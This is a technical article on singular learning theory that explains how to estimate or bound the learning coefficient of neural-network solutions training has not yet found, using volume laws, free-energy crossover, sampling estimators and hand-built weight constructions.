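# Estimating the learning coefficient of solutions a network has not yet found

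## The learning coefficient and the problem of an undiscovered solution

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how complex a solution is for a given statistical model. A larger λ means a more complex solution, one whose weights must lie in a smaller, more exactly specified part of the parameter space. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over the past two decades or so. The theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold.

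Researchers normally estimate λ from a trained network, but some of the more interesting questions concern solutions that training has not reached. An undiscovered solution, in this sense, is a setting of the weights (or a family of settings) that would lower the loss if training got there. For example, a network may have memorised its examples when somebody knows that it could also represent a general rule that fits the data better. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet considers two qualitatively different solutions to one problem. If we knew which had the lower λ, we could predict which one Bayesian learning will favour and, more speculatively, which one training is more likely to find. But the usual estimate requires a solution's weights, which researchers do not have for an undiscovered solution.

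### Volume near a solution

Start with a setting w* at which the loss L has a local minimum. L here is the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution and not over one finite training set. The excess loss at a nearby setting w is L(w) − L(w*). Draw a small ball around w* and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the excess loss stays below ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and Watanabe showed that under fairly general conditions it follows the law

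V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, took the exponent in this law as the definition of the local learning coefficient at w*. They also give it a reading in bits. When m = 1, halving a tolerance that is already small costs λ extra bits of precision in the weights.

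In small cases, λ can be calculated by hand. Consider two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that each range from −1 to 1, with the solution at zero. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter has no effect. The settings with loss below ε then form a strip, |w₁| < √ε, whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

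The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε wherever |w₁w₂| < √ε. This region is a cross along the axes whose arms thicken towards the centre. Let δ = √ε, and consider the quadrant where both weights are between 0 and 1. The part with w₁ < δ has area δ. For larger w₁, w₂ must be below δ/w₁, and integrating this bound from δ to 1 gives an area of δ log(1/δ). The total is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is again 1/2, but the multiplicity is now 2, which accounts for the logarithm. For a single parameter with loss w⁴, the region is the interval |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

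| Loss | Share of the range with loss below ε | λ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε/4 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| w₁² | √ε | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w₁²w₂² | √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 (m = 2) | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 10% | 1% |

Classical statistics deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different functions and the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum. Near the minimum, the loss is approximately a sum of d squares, one for each parameter. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is then roughly an ellipsoid whose d axes all shrink in proportion to √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. If only some directions affect the loss, and it is still a sum of squares, λ is half the number of those directions. In Murfet's example on AXRP, the loss has ten variables but is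 a sum of only eight squares, so λ = 4.

Counting squares can give the wrong λ. At the centre of the cross above, every second derivative of w₁²w₂² is zero, so a count would give λ = 0, but the volume gives 1/2. The general method is to find new coordinates u in which the loss is a single product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, and the change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · …. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and stretches volume by |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so we can ignore it and get λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the disc. Heisuke Hironaka proved that such coordinates exist, but finding them for a real model is hard. Murfet recalls that it took roughly one PhD student per model.

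Neural networks have a learning coefficient λ below d/2 because some changes to their weights leave the network's function unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the function. Solutions also differ in how much freedom they have, so we can't just subtract the redundant directions from d and treat the model as regular. If a unit's bias is so negative that it never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value, and a solution with several such units is correspondingly simpler. Watanabe (2024) explains in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that λ is strictly less than d/2 whenever the matrix of second derivatives at a minimum has zero determinant and the prior is positive there.

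A description of the task or algorithm, without any weights, does not determine λ, because λ measures complexity for one architecture on one data distribution. Lau and colleagues give a small example in which the function that is simpler to describe has the larger λ. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity is far simpler to describe, yet λ is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model computes the identity, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table. They concede that the example is contrived and leave open whether λ might track some more intrinsic simplicity in real networks.

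### The coefficient of a solution and of the whole space

Watanabe's original coefficient is global, because it comes from the volume of all parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the lowest possible. When several minima share that lowest loss, their volumes add, and for small ε the volume with the smallest exponent becomes much larger than the rest. For example, if a model has one parameter w and loss (w − 1)²(w + 1)⁴, the exponent is 1/2 around w = 1 and 1/4 around w = −1. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the low-loss interval has length 0.00005 around 1 and 0.014 around −1. The second is nearly three hundred times as long, and the ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

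*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) defines the global learning coefficient as the minimum of the local ones. The coefficient of any neighbourhood is likewise the minimum of the local coefficients inside it, so widening the ball around a solution can never raise the coefficient, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out.

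The global learning coefficient is of little use for an undiscovered solution because it depends only on the simplest of the solutions that reach the best possible loss. In practice, researchers also rarely have a global minimum to work with, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out. The quantity to estimate is instead the coefficient of a region around the particular solution.

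Even there, the choice of point matters. With loss w₁²w₂⁴, the settings (0, ½) and (½, 0) both have zero loss. The loss behaves like w₁² near the first, where λ is 1/2, and like w₂⁴ near the second, where λ is 1/4. The region as a whole has λ = 1/4, so someone who wrote down the first setting and calculated its coefficient correctly would get twice the solution's value. To link λ(w*) to Bayesian learning, Lau and colleagues have to rule out this problem by assuming that w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby.

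### Free energy and the crossover sample size

The exponent in a volume law matters because it controls how a Bayesian learner divides probability among solutions. After n data points, the posterior gives each setting w a weight φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)), where φ is the prior and L_n is the average loss on those n points. The free energy of a region is minus the log of its total weight, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior.

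A rough argument gives its form. Relative to w*, a setting with excess loss x carries a factor exp(−nx). If x is well below 1/n the factor is close to one, and if x is well above 1/n the setting hardly counts. The total weight is therefore about exp(−nL_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which by the volume law is c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Minus the log of this is

F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

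and Watanabe's theory proves it rigorously, under technical conditions. For a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the well-known Bayesian information criterion. One of the conditions, which limits how much the log-likelihood ratio can vary relative to its mean, holds automatically when the network can represent the truth exactly. Lau and colleagues say that for real data it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is.

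The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n. With little data, then, a simple and inaccurate solution can hold most of the posterior, and with enough data a more accurate and complex one takes over. Watanabe describes the posterior as jumping from one neighbourhood to another as the sample grows. The jump happens where the two free energies are equal. Write L₁ and λ₁ for the simpler solution, L₂ and λ₂ for the better one, and keep the two leading terms:

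nL₁ + λ₁ log n = nL₂ + λ₂ log n

With ΔL = L₁ − L₂ and Δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, both positive, this rearranges to

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

The n that satisfies it is the crossover sample size. The left side increases for n above 3, so only one root matters. If the better solution's λ is higher by 10 and its loss per data point is lower by 0.01, the ratio is 1,000 and the crossover comes at about 9,100 data points. If the better solution also has the lower λ, there is no crossover, since at leading order it has the lower free energy from the start. This applies to the Bayesian posterior; gradient descent may reach a solution at another point or not at all.

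The rule omits the log log n terms, which is harmless when the two multiplicities are equal and usually minor when they are not. It also replaces the loss on the actual sample with the population loss, so the crossover will vary around the predicted value from one dataset to another.

The constant terms are more troublesome. They include the prior's density at the solution, and a Gaussian prior penalizes a solution in proportion to the sum of its squared weights. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) keeps a constant difference Δc in the equation, which then reads n / log n = (Δλ + Δc / log n) / ΔL. For one pair of solutions in the paper's small network, including the constant moves the crossover from 327 data points to about 380, which is tolerable. But log n is only 13.8 at a million data points, so the effect of a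 constant that is large compared with Δλ would fade very slowly, and nobody understands these terms well. The formula is also asymptotic, and Chen and colleagues treat the sample size at which it becomes trustworthy as an empirical question.

### The sampling estimator and the input it needs

For trained weights there is a standard numerical method. Lau and colleagues estimate the local coefficient as

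λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of data points, L_n(w*) is the training loss at the solution, and E[L_n(w)] is the average training loss over settings w drawn at random near w*. The draws follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term in the exponent makes low-loss settings more likely, and the second keeps the draws near w*, more tightly when γ is larger.

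The factor β is an inverse temperature. A value below one weakens the influence of the data and lets the draws reach parameters with higher loss. The choice of β = 1/log n, which is about 0.07 for a million data points, comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average total loss equals the free energy exactly at some inverse temperature, and that this inverse temperature is 1/log n to leading order.

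The volume law explains why such an average should reveal λ. If the volume below excess loss x grows as x^λ, then the density of volume at excess loss x is proportional to x^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−nβx) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ. If random perturbations raise the loss only a little, λ is small and the solution is simple.

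The estimator draws samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent. The sampler starts at w*, and each step combines gradient descent on a small batch of data with the pull of the spring and some Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the method is usable on large networks. Its estimates have matched known values in deep linear networks, but no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues stress.

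Every part of this procedure uses w*. The walk begins there, the spring is anchored there, and the loss there is the baseline to subtract. The initialisation point is the first input in the pseudocode of Lau and colleagues, but for an undiscovered solution we don't have that point. Running the estimator from the weights that training has reached would measure the solution the network already has. Even if the walk happened to reach the better solution, the losses would drop below the baseline, and λ̂ could come out negative. One could search for a suitable w* first, but searching for weights with lower loss is just training, which has not yet found the solution.

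### Four substitutes and how to judge them

There are four ways round the missing w*:

- **Construction.** A person writes down explicit weights, or an explicit program, that solve the task, and derives an upper bound on λ from them; *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) supplies a bounding formula for one broad class of networks.
- **Exact calculation.** In a model small or regular enough in structure, algebra gives λ outright, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues now have an algorithm that does this for any polynomial loss in two parameters.
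- **Small instances.** Researchers shrink the task until training does find the solution, then apply the sampling estimator to the weights it found.
- **Extrapolation.** They measure λ at several sizes, fit a curve, and read off the value at a size where the solution has not appeared.

The obvious test of each estimate is how close it comes to the true λ. This test is demanding because the crossover rule uses the difference between two coefficients that may both be large. For example, if the current solution has λ = 1,000, the undiscovered one has λ = 1,010, and the gap in loss is 0.01, the crossover is at about 9,100 data points, as worked out above. If an estimate of the undiscovered solution's λ is 10% too high, at 1,111, the difference grows from 10 to 111, and the predicted crossover moves to about 131,000 data points.

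A method can fail that test and still be useful if it keeps two solutions in the right order. If the true coefficients are 40 and 50 and a method doubles both, it returns 80 and 100, which still correctly shows that the first solution is simpler. If it overstates the first by 30% and gets the second right, it returns 52 and 50, and the order is wrong. Ranking therefore depends on whether the errors are alike. There is some precedent for relying on comparisons, since Murfet says in AXRP that for language models he trusts changes in the estimated coefficient more than its absolute value. But those changes come from one estimator applied repeatedly to one network. Two hand-built solutions have no such common source of error, because the person who built them may have found efficient weights for one and inefficient weights for the other.

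## Upper bounds from weights built by hand

Weights written by hand to solve a task can give an upper bound on λ, even if training never finds them. Calculating how far each weight can move before the loss rises noticeably identifies part of the low-loss region. The whole region is at least as large as this part, and a larger low-loss volume means a smaller λ.

### Comparing volumes

Let w* be the hand-built weights, d numbers in all, and assume that the loss has a local minimum there. Sort the coordinates into two groups. The constrained ones, u₁ to u_c, must stay near particular values, which we can take to be zero. The free ones, v₁ to v_(d−c), can move anywhere inside some small box without changing the loss, as long as every u is zero. The next step is to find a constant C such that, throughout the box and for small u,

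L(u, v) − L(w*) ≤ C(u₁² + … + u_c²)

For a smooth loss, this step usually follows automatically. Every point of the box with u = 0 is a minimum, so the loss has zero slope there, and by Taylor's theorem it rises by at most a constant multiple of the squared distance from there.

If u₁² + … + u_c² is below ε/C, the excess loss is below ε. Those values of u fill a c-dimensional ball of radius √(ε/C), whose volume is proportional to ε^(c/2). The volume of the box of free coordinates does not depend on ε, so the low-loss volume V(ε) is at least a·ε^(c/2) for some positive constant a. By the volume law, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, up to a power of log(1/ε). If λ were greater than c/2, V(ε) would fall below this lower bound for small enough ε, so λ ≤ c/2.

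With no free coordinates, c equals d and the bound is d/2. Watanabe obtained this bound from the same quadratic inequality in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*. Kurumadani states the version with free coordinates in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) and credits it to Watanabe's 2009 textbook. The u's and v's need not be the raw weights, because a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged, as Lau and colleagues prove.

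Watanabe's paper has a small network on which to try this. The network computes a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x), and the function to learn is zero everywhere. Setting a₁ = a₂ = 0 gives the right output and leaves b₁ and b₂ free. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in size, the squared output is at most 2(a₁² + a₂²). Only two coordinates are constrained, so λ ≤ 1, compared with 2 from counting all four parameters. Watanabe's exact answer, found by resolution of singularities, is 2/3. The bound is too high because it doesn't account for larger a's being harmless when the b's are small. The next section covers how large such gaps can get.

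### A small ReLU network inside a large one

For neural networks, a natural construction is to copy a small network into a larger one. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) assumes that the data come from a ReLU network, called the generating network, with Gaussian noise added to its outputs. The learner is a second ReLU network with the same inputs and outputs, but it may be deeper and wider. Each of its hidden layers must be at least as wide as the corresponding layer of the generating network, and any extra layer must be at least as wide as the generating network's last hidden layer.

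We embed the generating network in the learner by copying its weights and biases to the same number of units in each hidden layer. The remaining units are spare and must not disturb the copied ones. This is easy to arrange beyond the first hidden layer, where a spare unit's inputs are ReLU outputs and so are never negative. If the unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, its output is zero on every input. Those parameters are then free as long as they stay negative, and the unit's outgoing weights are free to take any value because they only multiply zero.

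Extra layers have to pass the copied units' signals along. In the simplest arrangement, the weights between copied units form an identity matrix. Positive biases keep the input to each ReLU positive, so that the ReLU acts linearly, and the output layer subtracts what the biases add. Nagayasu and Watanabe let the matrix's entries vary by small positive amounts and adjust the output weights to undo the effect. The weights of the extra layers are therefore free as well, and only the output layer has to match a target, which depends on the other weights.

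Spare units in the first hidden layer are harder to keep off, because they receive the raw inputs. If the inputs are never negative, negative weights and a negative bias keep a unit off, as before. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives an example with two nonnegative inputs, where a unit that receives −x₁ − x₂ − 1 never fires and can be removed. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias is enough. For example, with ten inputs between −1 and 1 and incoming weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the weighted sum never exceeds 1, so any bias below −1 keeps the unit off. But if inputs can be arbitrarily large in either direction, a unit with nonzero incoming weights will fire on some of them, whatever its bias. The construction then has to hold the unit's outgoing weights near zero, which adds constrained coordinates.

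Let H*₁, H*₂, …, H*_N* be the widths of the generating network's layers, from inputs to outputs, and let H₂ be the width of the learner's first hidden layer. Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that the average free energy satisfies

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + constant

where S is the entropy of the data source. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, then

λ_ReLU = ½ Σ H*ₖ(H*ₖ₋₁ + 1), summed from k = 2 to N*

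which is half the number of parameters in the generating network. This is the favourable case. In general there is an extra term, ½H*₃(H₂ − H*₂), for the outgoing weights of spare units in the first hidden layer.

A ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss is not analytic and Watanabe's standard theorems do not apply. The theorem therefore concerns the free energy. The proof is still a volume comparison, with 1/n in place of ε. Nagayasu and Watanabe consider only parameter settings whose constrained weights lie within about 1/√n of their targets. If the inputs have a finite mean square, the excess loss on this set is at most a constant divided by n. The set's volume is proportional to n^(−λ_ReLU). Leaving out the rest of the parameter space can only raise the free energy, so the result is an upper bound. If the free energy has the usual leading term λ log n, then λ ≤ λ_ReLU.

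For example, suppose the generating network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output. It has 5 × 11 + 1 × 6 = 61 parameters, so the favourable bound is half that, 30.5. A learner with 100 hidden units has 100 × 11 + 101 = 1,201 parameters, half of which is 600.5. Counting the learner's free parameters confirms the favourable bound. Each of the 95 spare units has ten incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so 12 × 95 = 1,140 parameters are free, which leaves 61 constrained. In the general case the spare units' 95 outgoing weights are also constrained, which adds ½ × 1 × 95 = 47.5 and raises the bound to 78.

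The favourable bound does not depend on depth. Adding two hidden layers of 100 units each to the learner raises its parameter count to 21,401 and the naive value to 10,700.5, but the bound is still 30.5.

An upper bound on the undiscovered solution's λ is also useful in the crossover rule. A larger λ for the better solution delays the crossover, so a ceiling on λ gives a latest sample size, to leading order. Suppose that the learner's current solution has λ = 20 and a loss that is 0.01 higher:

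| What we count | Constrained parameters | Bound on λ | Latest crossover (data points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every parameter of the learner | 1,201 | 600.5 | about 790,000 |
| Embedding, unrestricted inputs | 156 | 78 | about 64,000 |
| Embedding, bounded or nonnegative inputs | 61 | 30.5 | about 9,600 |

These figures leave out the constant in the free energy, which can be large for a construction with many free parameters. A free parameter doesn't affect the exponent, but it must still lie inside its box, and the prior may give that box little probability. Suppose that each of the ten inputs can take any value from −1 to 1 and that the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 for every parameter. A spare unit stays off on every input only if its bias is below minus the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. About one setting in 80 million drawn from the prior meets this condition.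 For 95 units, this adds about 1,730 to the bound on the free energy, which moves the latest crossover from 9,600 data points to about 186,000.

At that scale it is better to hold the outgoing weights near zero and accept a bound of 78, even though the inputs are bounded. If the prior lets biases range from −10 to 10, a quarter of the settings keep a unit off, so the penalty falls to about 130 and the latest crossover to about 24,000. So the construction with the smallest exponent does not always give the best prediction with a realistic amount of data.

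### Which solutions the bound limits

The volume comparison gives an upper bound on λ in the region around the hand-built weights. The coefficient of a larger region is the minimum of the local coefficients inside it, so the same bound applies to the smallest coefficient among all weights that compute the same function. If several constructions compute that function, the lowest of their bounds is therefore the tightest.

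*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) names three basic ways to embed a network in a wider one: unit replication, inactive units and inactive propagation. The choice of embedding can change the bound. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* compares two constructions for tanh networks with one input and no biases. For example, the generating network might have two hidden units and one output, and the learner three hidden units. The learner then has six parameters, so d/2 is 3. If the spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, the paper's formula gives a bound of 2.5. If the outgoing weight is zero but the incoming weight copies that of a unit already in use, the bound is 2.25. The smaller value equals the exact coefficient, which Aoyagi had already derived.

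With one spare unit, duplication gives a tighter bound than zeroing because the original unit can compensate for its copy. Let a be the spare unit's outgoing weight and δ the difference between the two incoming weights. A small change in the original unit's outgoing weight cancels the largest disturbance to the output, which is proportional to a. A small change in its incoming weight cancels the next largest, which is proportional to aδ. The remaining disturbance is proportional to aδ², so the loss behaves like a²δ⁴, which has an exponent of 1/4. With the zeroed unit, whose incoming weight is b, nothing cancels the disturbance ab, and the loss a²b² has an exponent of 1/2. The four weights of the generating network add 2 in both constructions. But for these single-output networks, zeroing gives the tighter bound once there are more than nine spare units. Finding a valid bound with one construction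 doesn't show whether another would give a tighter one.

Even the best upper bound may not hold at the weights that training reaches, because solutions that compute the same function can have different coefficients. The clearest examples are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Suppose a network has two 2 × 2 matrices whose product should be zero. If the second is the identity, all four entries of the first must be zero, so λ = 2. If instead both have rank one, and the second sends every output of the first to zero, nearby solutions have five free directions out of eight, and λ = 3/2. The rank-one construction therefore gives a correct bound of 3/2 for the zero function, but a network trained to the solution with the identity matrix would have a coefficient of 2.

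This matters little for a Bayesian learner with enough data, because the posterior concentrates on the simplest of several equally good solutions, but gradient descent may settle at another one.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that in deep linear networks, λ always equals half the number of constrained directions, counted where solutions near the chosen point have the most freedom. In other models, half that number is only an upper bound, so even the construction with the most free directions could give too high an estimate of λ.

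### Running the sampling estimator at hand-built weights

One could also set a network to the hand-built weights and run the sampling estimator there, instead of counting free directions. The estimator works the same way whether its starting weights were trained or built by hand. This could remove much of the slack, because the sampler responds to the shape of the loss, not just to the directions someone identified as free.

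But the weights must be at or very close to a local minimum, because the estimator uses the loss at w* as its baseline. If a nearby setting has a loss lower by e, the sampler drifts towards it, and the estimate drops by roughly nβe, where nβ = n/log n. For example, a single weight with loss w² has λ = 1/2. If the estimator starts at w = 0.1 instead of 0, the baseline is too high by 0.01. With 10,000 data points, nβ is about 1,086, so the estimate comes out near −10.4. Lau and colleagues list starting away from a minimum as one cause of negative estimates. With a million data points, an excess loss of 0.000014 lowers the estimate by about 1.

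Weights built by hand can solve the task without being at a minimum of the loss. For example, a hand-built classifier may pick the right label every time, but cross-entropy loss still penalizes any probability short of certainty. Each doubling of the output weights makes the classifier more confident and lowers the loss, so no finite setting is a minimum. A different problem arises when a small network that fits the data only approximately is embedded in a larger one. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, prove that a point of zero slope in a network with H − 1 hidden units always gives whole lines of such points in a network with H. The estimator requires a minimum, but some of these points may be saddles, from which the larger network can still reduce its loss.

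One remedy is to train briefly from the hand-built weights until the loss settles, then check that the network still uses the intended solution. Another is to replace the data's labels with the hand-built network's outputs and use squared error. The hand-built weights then have zero excess loss, so they are a global minimum. But the estimate would describe the task of imitating that network under squared error, and λ for that task may differ from λ for the original task and loss.

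Lau and colleagues used self-generated data in this way for deep linear networks. They drew the weight matrices at random, reduced the rank of some of them, generated data from the resulting network, and ran the estimator at those weights without any training. Over more than 500 networks, with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates were close to the theoretical coefficients. The estimates remained accurate when they first used ordinary training to find a minimum, which is some reassurance about the first remedy. However, they compared the estimates with the lowest theoretical coefficient over all solutions, and the random weights might have had a higher one.

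Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by building weights whose own coefficient they could calculate. They started from matrices of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column, then applied a random change of basis, which leaves λ unchanged. In their "special" solutions, every layer has its ones in the same positions, and λ is the lowest possible for the function. In their "generic" solutions, the number and positions of the ones vary between layers, and λ is usually higher. Calculating λ for generic solutions requires integer optimization, which limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters, while the special ones went up to about 100 million.

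Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the standard sampler, gave accurate estimates at generic solutions but consistently low ones at special solutions. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight gave estimates that were too high at generic solutions but varied less. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. Hand-built weights often contain many exact zeros and idle units, so they may well resemble the special solutions more than trained weights do. If one construction is much more degenerate than another, the sampler's bias could differ between them and reverse a close ranking.

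After linear networks, the obvious place to try the method is a transformer compiled from a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights for testing interpretability tools. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a language that can express loops. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the learning coefficient at weights from either compiler.

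The experiment looks feasible for small programs, but the result would apply only to the compiled network's architecture. Estimating λ for a larger transformer that might learn the same algorithm would require embedding the compiled weights in it and deciding how to handle the parts they leave unused, as Nagayasu and Watanabe did for ReLU networks. *Tracr* also lists efficiency as a limitation of compiled models. If a compiler uses more weights than an algorithm needs, even a perfect estimate at those weights could lie well above the lowest coefficient for the function.

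## How far an upper bound can lie above the true value

For a two-unit tanh network learning the zero function, setting the output weights to zero gave a bound of 1, when the exact coefficient is 2/3. The gap grows with the width of the network. With one input, one output and H hidden units, the network computes a₁tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x). Setting every a to zero then gives a bound of H/2. Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact coefficient in 2005, and Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it as

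λ = (H + ⌊√H⌋² + ⌊√H⌋) / (4⌊√H⌋ + 2)

where ⌊√H⌋ is √H rounded down to a whole number.

| Hidden units H | Bound H/2 | Exact λ | Bound divided by exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |

When H is a perfect square, the formula reduces to √H/2, so the bound is too high by a factor of √H.

### Shrinking the input weights

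H/2 is the correct local coefficient at most settings where the output weights are zero. If the b's are nonzero and all have different absolute values, the H tanh curves are linearly independent. The output weights then cannot cancel one another, so each must stay near zero, and the local coefficient is exactly H/2. But the solution also includes the point where every b is zero. The local coefficient is lower there, and that lower value is the coefficient of the whole solution.

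Near that point, tanh(bx) is approximately bx − (bx)³/3 + …, so the network's output is a series in x, x³, x⁵ and so on. Up to constants, the coefficients of this series are

g₁ = Σ aₕbₕ, g₂ = Σ aₕbₕ³, g₃ = Σ aₕbₕ⁵, …

For the loss to stay below ε, each g_k must be no larger than about √ε. If every input weight is smaller than some radius ρ, then g_k is at most a constant times ρ^(2k−1). Once this bound is below √ε, the k-th condition holds for any output weights of ordinary size. As the input weights shrink, the high-order conditions are the first to hold automatically, so fewer conditions constrain the output weights.

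This freedom has a price, since small input weights occupy little volume. Let ρ = ε^t. Confining H input weights to this radius multiplies the volume by ε^(Ht). The k-th condition on the output weights multiplies it by √ε/ρ^(2k−1), or by nothing if the condition already holds. The total exponent is

Ht + Σ max(0, ½ − (2k−1)t), summed from k = 1 to H

and by the volume comparison every choice of t gives an upper bound on λ. At t = 0, where the input weights do not shrink at all, the exponent is H/2. With four hidden units the best choice is t = 1/6. Shrinking the input weights costs 4/6, the first condition costs ½ − 1/6 = 1/3, and the other three conditions cost nothing. The total is 1, the exact coefficient. With 100 hidden units and t = 1/40, only ten of the hundred conditions still restrict the output weights, and the exponent is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Choosing the best t reproduces the exact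 formula for every H.

Watanabe does the same calculation on the free energy, with 1/n in place of ε. For fixed input weights the network is linear in its output weights, so the integral over them is Gaussian. With N outputs, this integral is proportional to det(nI(b) + 1)^(−N/2), where I(b) is the matrix of average products between the hidden units' outputs. He integrates it over input weights no larger than n^(−t), which gives an upper bound on the free energy, and then picks the t that minimizes the bound.

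Both 50 and 5 are limits for very large n. For 100 hidden units, the radius n^(−1/40) is still 0.71 at a million data points and reaches 0.1 only at 10⁴⁰. The value of 50 at fixed input weights also needs a very large n. In Watanabe's formula for the generalization error, a direction counts fully only when n times its eigenvalue of I(b) is well above one, and most of these eigenvalues are tiny because a hundred tanh curves of a single input are so alike.

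### A counting rule for three-layer networks

Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* extends this kind of bound to other activation functions and to targets other than zero. Its formula counts terms of the Taylor series that the output weights may have to cancel. The count starts with the terms of lowest degree in the input weights and continues until the degrees add up to the number of input weights on the spare units. If the last term would exceed that total, only the fraction that fits is counted. The count stops early if it reaches the number of output weights on the spare units. Adding the count to the rank of the Fisher information matrix at the chosen point gives an upper bound on 2λ. In the cases here, that rank is the number of parameters in the units that the function needs.

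For the one-input tanh network learning zero, there is one item of each size 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the total size of the chosen items can be at most H. When H = 4, the items of sizes 1 and 3 fit, so 2λ ≤ 2. When H = 100, exactly ten items fit, so 2λ ≤ 10. Maximizing the number of items and minimizing over t are dual forms of one linear optimization problem, so they give the same bound.

The prices are the orders of the derivatives of the activation function that do not vanish at zero. The rule covers any analytic activation that is zero at zero and is not a polynomial, if certain functions of the input are linearly independent. It also covers polynomial activations when the function to learn is zero. ReLU is outside it, because of the kink. Applied to the zero function with one input and one output, the rule gives these bounds:

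| Activation | Prices | Bound, H = 100 | Bound, H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, sin, arctan | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 5 | 50 |
| swish, GELU | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 5.2 | 50.2 |
| eˣ − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 6.8 | 70.5 |

Setting the output weights to zero would give upper bounds of 50 and 5,000 in every row. With one input and an activation whose Taylor series has evenly spaced exponents, such as tanh or eˣ − 1, the rule agrees with exact coefficients that Aoyagi derived earlier. The exponents for swish and GELU are not evenly spaced, so this comparison does not cover them.

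The paper also considers a network with four tanh units, only one of which is needed to represent the target function. That unit has two parameters. Setting the output weights of the three spare units to zero constrains three more, so the simple bound is 5/2. If the input weights of the spare units are also zero, a knapsack of capacity 3 holds the item of size 1 and two-thirds of the item of size 3, and the bound falls to ½(2 + 5/3) = 11/6. If the spare units instead have the same input weight as the needed unit, the item sizes are 2, 3, 4 and so on. The same knapsack then holds 4/3 items, and the bound is ½(2 + 4/3) = 5/3, which is exact.

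The rule can still be too high when there are several inputs. For a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs that learns the zero map, the rule gives d²/2, while the true coefficient is 3d²/8 for even d. The derivation covers only input weights in general position, so it misses the simplest solutions here, which are pairs of rank-d/2 matrices like the 2 × 2 pair in the previous section. Unlike the gap in the tanh example, this one stays at a factor of 4/3 for every even width.

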